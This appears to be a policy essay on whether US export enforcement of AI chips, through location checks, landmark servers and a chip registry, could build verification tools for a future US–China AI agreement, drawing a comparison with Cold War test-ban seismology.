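People who expect enforcement to damage trust have other evidence besides the H20. The United States would be introducing location checks as part of a policy meant to keep the best chips away from China. A Chinese official later asked to accept the same checks in a treaty would reasonably wonder what else they reported to Washington. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce a rule, for example by disabling a chip, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A Chinese negotiator may remember that the Chip Security Act originally called for a study of such tools, though lawmakers later dropped the clause.

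Those who expect enforcement to help argue that negotiators will not sign an agreement that relies on untried technology. Baker and colleagues write that pilot programmes, investment and deliberate attempts to break the tools will determine whether states see "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies". Export enforcement could be a large pilot programme. A few years of checking chips in Southeast Asia would show how often honest data centres miss a check, how many landmark servers a country needs, and what smugglers try first, which engineers can't learn in a laboratory.

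Baker and colleagues also see a possible bargain. If the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might replace some blanket restrictions on countries with checks on particular uses, and American companies could sell more chips. Those being checked would view the checks differently if they led to looser controls and not only to penalties.

I think the benefit depends mostly on who sees the results. Knowledge about false alarms and attacks would be useful to any country's verifiers, but an enforcer has good reasons to keep it secret, since smugglers would read it too. Nvidia has commercial reasons to do the same. If only the US government and Nvidia see the results, other governments will see that the US tracks chips but learn little from the trial. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by publishing the protocol and the failure rates of honest users, while withholding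 details of open investigations.

The damage to trust also seems smaller for some tools than for others. Auditors who count servers resemble the inspectors in other inspection regimes, and both governments could train them. Closed firmware that only an American company can inspect is the hardest tool to reuse.

### Open designs and shared landmark servers

Baker and colleagues propose that states vet and use open designs for the parts of a chip that handle security. Engineers would publish a design for a part such as the unit that stores a chip's key and checks its firmware, and experts from both countries would examine it for flaws. Manufacturers would then build it into AI chips, and inspectors would scan randomly chosen chips to see whether their physical layout matched the published design. All of these steps are still research problems or decisions that chipmakers have not taken. The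 scanning matters as much as the published design, because a factory could secretly alter a chip even if the design had no flaws.

A design open to inspection would answer the Chinese regulator's questions about the H20 much better than a denial from Nvidia, since Chinese engineers could look for a backdoor themselves. It would also help BIS, which now has to take Nvidia's word for much of what happens inside a chip. But someone would still have to issue the keys, and if Nvidia still certified every chip, a Chinese verifier would have to trust its certificates. The states could instead record each chip's key together at the factory, which would be much more intrusive than anything in US export law.

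The timing part of a location check transfers to an international agreement more easily than the cryptographic key. China could time an American chip from its own landmark server without trusting American clocks. Each side could run its own servers and ignore the other's.

Landmark servers would be harder to place under an international agreement. BIS can check chips in Malaysia from a server in Singapore, and need not install anything in China. A treaty would have to locate chips inside China, and a server in Seoul could at best show that a Beijing data centre is within about 950 km of Seoul, an area that also includes Shanghai and Osaka. The United States would therefore want landmark servers in China, and China would want them in the United States. A host government could interfere with servers on its territory, for instance by seizing them or copying their keys.

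Jointly run servers in sealed enclosures that both sides had inspected would reduce that risk and give both the same measurements to use in a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for the small trusted computing centres that would re-run samples of declared work. The financial cost would be trivial, as it is for export enforcement. The political difficulty would be greater, although a rack of timing equipment in a commercial data centre is much less intrusive than a resident inspector. It might be a sensible early project for two governments that want to try cooperating, because a failure would reveal little about either side's AI.

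Neither open designs nor shared servers would help to find a chip that never replies.

### Would a chip registry kept now help later?

Rehman wants the Chip Security Act's optional registry to be compulsory. She spends only one sentence on its value to a treaty and says her post is not deeply researched, but seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would need a similar registry.

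The argument for collecting records now is that the information disappears. A reseller that goes out of business in 2028 cannot tell an inspector in 2032 who bought its servers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most existing chips would enter a treaty regime through state declarations, and a verifier needs an independent record to check them. If BIS had kept the serial numbers of missing exports, American negotiators could give China the list and ask where the chips were. China could refuse to answer, but Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation.

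A registry would add most to what outsiders know about where chips are, and about the smaller owners from whom smugglers tend to buy. Using sales records and other public sources, Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners that Epoch AI does not name, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Ownership is therefore mostly known for the big companies. But Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of all the chips to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large data centres.

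The November rule now requires sellers that use its exemption for American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to send BIS monthly reports of the product, quantity, destination and parties to each sale. National Law Review's list of the required contents does not include serial numbers. The rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose members had to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. BIS will therefore know more about which chips arrive in these countries, but may know less about which are still there. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. China might accept a record held by Malaysia more readily than one held by BIS.

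An enforcement agency might not think to record which chips have failed, but without those records a treaty inspector could not tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, an exporter with a million chips abroad would then lose track of about 22,500 over five years. That is 30 times the number of H100s that trigger the remote-access rule, and more than twice the number in a data centre that satellites can reliably detect.

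The registry would help verify China's compliance but not America's. American negotiators could use it to test what China said about American chips, but it would not cover Huawei's chips or the American data centres that China would want to check. China has no obvious reason to trust a list that BIS compiled, although it could compare the list with chips its own inspectors had seen. The United States could make the registry more useful for a treaty by including chips installed at home. The June amendment does not do this, and American cloud companies would probably oppose it.

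Even so, a registry of exported chips seems worth having, because its use in ordinary investigations would justify building it, and adding a few fields would take little extra work. For a later treaty, the important fields would be the chip's serial number, the certificate for its key, each change of owner, the building it is in, and when and how it was destroyed. An export officer needs the first few anyway. Recording the chip's destruction takes the officer little effort, and no inspector could reconstruct that information afterwards.

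## Is export enforcement a dependable source of demand?

A registry of exported chips would help a treaty inspector in 2032 only if BIS kept it up to date until then, and BIS will do that only while the US government is worried about smuggling. Treaty supporters can therefore rely on enforcement as a source of demand for verification tools if nobody else would have paid for them and the government stays worried until they are finished, but neither condition is certain.

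### Would somebody else have paid?

Companies also buy some of this technology for reasons unrelated to export enforcement. Confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted while a rented processor works on it, depends on attestation, in which the chip signs a message. Nvidia announced the H100 with confidential computing in March 2022, more than six months before the first export controls on AI chips. Export enforcement therefore can't be the reason the H100 can sign messages, which is the hardest part of a location check to add later. Nvidia's monitoring software also has commercial uses.

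Lucid Computing sells the closest thing to a commercial location check, which is hardware-signed evidence of where an AI model runs. The company has fifteen people and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). A European hospital might have a contract promising that its patients' data will stay in the European Union, but at present it has to trust the cloud company to keep that promise. Like BIS, the hospital needs a check that the data centre's operator cannot fake. The $13 million would roughly cover a year of the most expensive landmark network that IAPS researchers have costed.

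Commercial demand does not extend to smuggled chips, because customers pay for proof about machines they want to rent, and smugglers do not offer machines for rent. If the market grew, honest data centres would become easy to verify, but smuggled chips would still not respond to verification requests. The missing responses would help an investigator only if somebody kept a list of the chips that should respond. The market also depends partly on government. Nexithon Technologies describes Lucid's plan as a bet that regulators will force companies to produce evidence, although the rules are mostly about where data may be kept.

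Philanthropists have paid for the harder tools, or at least offered to. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million under its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which has now closed. It wanted a fuller prototype of the ping-based check, accurate to about 100 to 500 km, because the existing prototype trusts the server's ordinary processor instead of having the GPU sign the reply. It also offered money for work that no export rule requires:

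- "offline licensing", in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a fresh signed licence;
- sensors that infer from power use or heat whether a chip is training a model or answering users;
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit around existing Nvidia chips;
- teams, or public competitions, that try to break all of these.

The government's own plans include no research budget, and Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals is the closest thing to one. Longview gave three purposes for it: enforcing export controls, protecting AI models from theft and checking compliance with international agreements. The last two would remain even if smuggling stopped. The upper end of Longview's funding range is close to what CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government, but Longview's money would pay for engineering instead of staff. Coefficient Giving, another large donor, has also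 invited proposals on governing computing power and on international AI governance, among many other subjects, according to the grants database Granted AI.

Ten million dollars can pay for prototypes and for people to attack them. It can't put anything into Nvidia's firmware without Nvidia's agreement.

### Has diplomacy brought any money?

In 2026, people who would be subject to an AI agreement started asking for tools to verify compliance. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The software developer Simon Willison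 later gave the total as 1,324.

An AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can confirm everyone is slowing at once, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is a demand for treaty verification in nearly Scher and Thiergart's sense, and it unusually came from those likely to be inspected. The signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown, and they did not offer money or name a sum in their statement.

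Over the next ten weeks, large sums went to other work. On 8 October the White House announced more than $6 billion of science initiatives by government, industry, universities and philanthropists. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists work on fusion, quantum computing and chip design among them, but nothing on verification. Nvidia accounted for $1 billion of the industry pledges. It has separately promised $250 million over five years to AI safety research in Britain, but Dina's *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that this means access to computing power through Nvidia's cloud partners, and that the parties had not yet agreed anything.

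The diplomatic news is more encouraging than the financial news. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

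None of these commitments creates much work for chip engineers. An incident channel depends on officials responding, and human approval of strikes depends on military procedure, which engineers can't check by inspecting a GPU. A researcher writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and warns that rivalry may overshadow it. Neither government appears to have announced any funding for verification tools as a result of the talks. That could change quickly if negotiators agreed on a rule about training runs or chip numbers, because the governments would then have compliance to check.

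### What if Washington simply sells the chips?

Smuggling exists because Chinese buyers want chips that they can't get legally, and the US government has been changing what they can get. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November show that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, the chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

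Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had reached the buyers by May and that Kessler said in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, because an H200 matches an H100's peak speed and AMD's chip is somewhat faster. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

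Legal sales on that scale would hurt smugglers less than one might expect. Suppose an H200 costs $30,000 outside China and a smuggler charges another $6,000 to bring it in. The administration's plan gives the US government a 25 percent fee on legal sales. If Nvidia added the fee to its price, a legal H200 would cost $37,500 and a smuggled one $36,000, so smugglers could still undercut legal sales. The cap on the number of chips matters more. Companies often request more than they need, but approving a quarter of the chips they request would still leave a lot of demand unmet. Smugglers would also keep customers who could never get a licence or who want Blackwell chips.

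Legal chip sales to China would shift demand for verification towards checks on who has the chips and how they are used. A ping check that tests whether a chip is outside China is useless for a chip licensed to be there. BIS would want to know whether Tencent's chips had stayed with Tencent and what Tencent was doing with them, especially since the Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in January 2025. A check accurate to 100 km could not tell one Shenzhen data centre from another, and American inspectors would need China's permission to visit. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes a committee statement that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low, so BIS might struggle to rely on the seller's own assessment. RedState is a conservative site that takes a side in the affair, but the quotation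 is the committee's.

### What if Congress bans them?

Of the possible policies, a ban on chip sales to China combined with limits on renting would give exporters and BIS the most reason to track chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips abroad. With no legal sales and less legal renting, a smuggled Blackwell would be worth more in China, and some companies that now rent in Malaysia would presumably want hardware again.

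The guaranteed part of the ban might overlap with the basic chip security requirement by only six months, though. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026 and the 18 months start then, that part of the ban ends in June 2028. Under the June amendment, the security requirement would not have to start until December 2027. Commerce's first study of stronger mechanisms would not be due until six months after the ban could end. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that the United States could let China buy Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced chips. A company considering tamper-proof hardware for Blackwells would have reason to fear that the chips would be legal to sell to China before it had finished developing the hardware.

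The demand could move to newer chips instead of disappearing. If Washington keeps the latest generation out of China and allows exports of older chips, exporters will always have some chips worth tracking. That shift would favor verification technology, because newer Nvidia chips are better at attestation than older ones.

### What if China stops wanting them?

Huawei is the biggest long-run threat to the smuggling trade. Smuggled American chips would lose much of their value if Chinese companies could buy enough good domestic chips, or if Beijing enforced a preference for domestic ones. Chinese commentators already argue that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They would argue this whether or not it was true, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, so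 the switch to domestic chips is not close to complete.

If Chinese-made chips replaced smuggled ones, BIS would have less need for location checks, while treaty verification would become harder. Verifiers would have fewer smuggled chips to account for but many more domestic ones, which the tools funded by export enforcement would not cover. The MATCH Act, also in the defence bill, would make this less likely by limiting the chipmaking equipment that China can buy. That would keep Chinese chips scarcer and smuggled ones valuable for longer.

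### How steady is the politics?

Congress is unlikely to lose interest in chip controls soon, even though the current push is partly due to luck. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* credits the Huang affair with reviving the bills, and attention to scandals fades, but both parties supported chip controls before the affair broke. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act unanimously in March. Democrats, whose Senate leader cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason to act, will take the Senate majority in January 2027, according to Kasanmascheff.

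The White House is less predictable. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Asked in November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said he didn't think anyone would want to insult China just before a visit. His trade truce with China runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the latest chip rules. A president who wanted a deal might offer softer enforcement as part of it. Diplomacy could one day replace enforcement as the reason to build verification tools, but it could weaken enforcement before then.

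Researchers have already lost one regulatory reason for their work. Longview Philanthropy was interested in bandwidth limiters, which stop a thief from copying a large AI model quickly, partly because US export controls required such limits in certain places. Those requirements seem to have come from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also controlled exports of the most advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed its control on models. A company that built a product in 2025 to comply with the rule could therefore rely on a legal requirement for less than two years, and BIS said it had never enforced the rule.

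An Act of Congress would be harder to drop than a rule because Commerce could not rescind it. However, the June amendment would let the Secretary settle for audits.

### Do cheap checks crowd out harder ones?

Even dependable demand might fund the wrong technology. The toughest option on the Chip Security Act's list is a ping check of a chip's location, and exporters would assign their security engineers to that or to nothing. Lawmakers might then consider the problem solved, leaving a treaty negotiator in 2030 with a working system for locating chips but no way to tell what they are computing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at CSET, gives this worry some support. It concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have significant shortcomings which have received too little attention.

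But harder tools need the same parts. For offline licensing, the chip must hold a key that its owner cannot overwrite and must refuse to start with altered firmware, or the owner could delete the feature. A ping check signed inside the GPU needs both protections too. If smugglers or hired testers found a flaw in either, engineers would learn about it years before a treaty relied on these protections. Longview Philanthropy made the same point about shared parts, and wanted testers to look especially for flaws that only a new generation of chips could fix.

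Under CSET's recommendations, enforcement might also create standards and suppliers. BIS would first let each company choose its own form of location verification, so that industry could develop and test solutions. It could later require the ones that worked. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent operator certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. A company that had run a network of these servers for five years would be a much more credible candidate for a treaty's technical staff than a company with a prototype. But exporters could all choose audits during the free-choice period, in which case industry would gain no experience with chip-based location verification.

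The worry that location checks will crowd out other verification work looks overstated for engineers, because the firmware for a ping check probably takes too little work to occupy many of the people who could otherwise build secure enclosures. A loss of political attention is more plausible, but harder to measure. The reply that location checks provide building blocks for treaty verification holds for keys, firmware and attestation, but not for everything a treaty needs. Power sensors, network taps and trusted centres for re-running work rely on different skills, and even a decade of successful location checks would teach engineers little about them. A rule would help most if it required the GPU itself to sign the reply, and independent testers to try to break the system and publish at least their general findings. Without those conditions, a location check could rely on the server's ordinary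 processor and use none of the security that harder tools depend on.

### Who paid for the seismology of test bans?

The United States has paid for treaty verification before there was a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear weapons tests on 31 October 1958. American policy was to sign only if an effective control system could police the ban, according to the 1961 paper *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Underground tests were the difficulty because, from a distance, their tremors can look like those of an earthquake. American data from tests that autumn suggested that the detection system the negotiators had in mind was weaker than they had thought. The State Department asked for help, and the president's science adviser appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways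 to restore the system's capability.

On 2 September 1959, the Defense Department responded to the panel's report by starting a research programme under its Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. Project Vela Uniform was the part that dealt with underground explosions. In May 1960 President Eisenhower announced a major expansion to support the negotiations. Spending rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country, according to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961). That rate is roughly $700 million a year in today's money, considerably more than BIS's entire budget request for fiscal 2027.

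The money paid for basic seismology, new instruments, prototype detection stations and experimental explosions. The agency also oversaw a worldwide network of standard seismographs and funded research in other countries, according to DARPA's *Vela*. The prospect of a treaty also affected the planning of the experiments. When officials discussed one explosion that the Berkner panel had recommended, someone asked whether the Americans would have to hide any instruments if Soviet representatives attended, and was told that Soviet scientists could examine all of them. By contrast, people designing a location check for BIS don't have to consider whether Chinese engineers may inspect it.

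Diplomacy can create demand for verification technology, and has done so on a much larger scale than export enforcement. This happened because negotiators had a specific rule in mind and a specific reason they couldn't verify it. The US–China dialogue has so far produced neither.

Diplomatic demand was not steady either. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so no treaty yet required the programme's main work, which was detecting them. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The agency's annual seismic research budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and recovered only to $16 million by 1987, not adjusted for inflation. In the 1990s, funding for one university programme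 was so unstable that many leading seismologists stayed out of it. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, 37 years after the research began.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The programme's official purpose was to improve American ability to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions, and the Pentagon would have wanted to know about Soviet bombs with or without a treaty. Domestic security was therefore a motive from the start, much as it is with chip smuggling, and the budgets do not show how much of the funding was due to each motive. A single case also can't show that enforcement would be a less dependable source of demand.

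Chip verification also differs from seismology in that a location check needs the chipmaker's cooperation, which favours enforcement as a source of demand. A seismograph in Norway can pick up an explosion in Kazakhstan without help from the Soviet government or the bomb's builders, and the Pentagon could buy seismographs from anyone who made good ones. A research agency with Vela's budget could pay for every landmark server and laboratory test that a treaty might need, but it could not make Nvidia install the resulting technology, as the US government can under export law.
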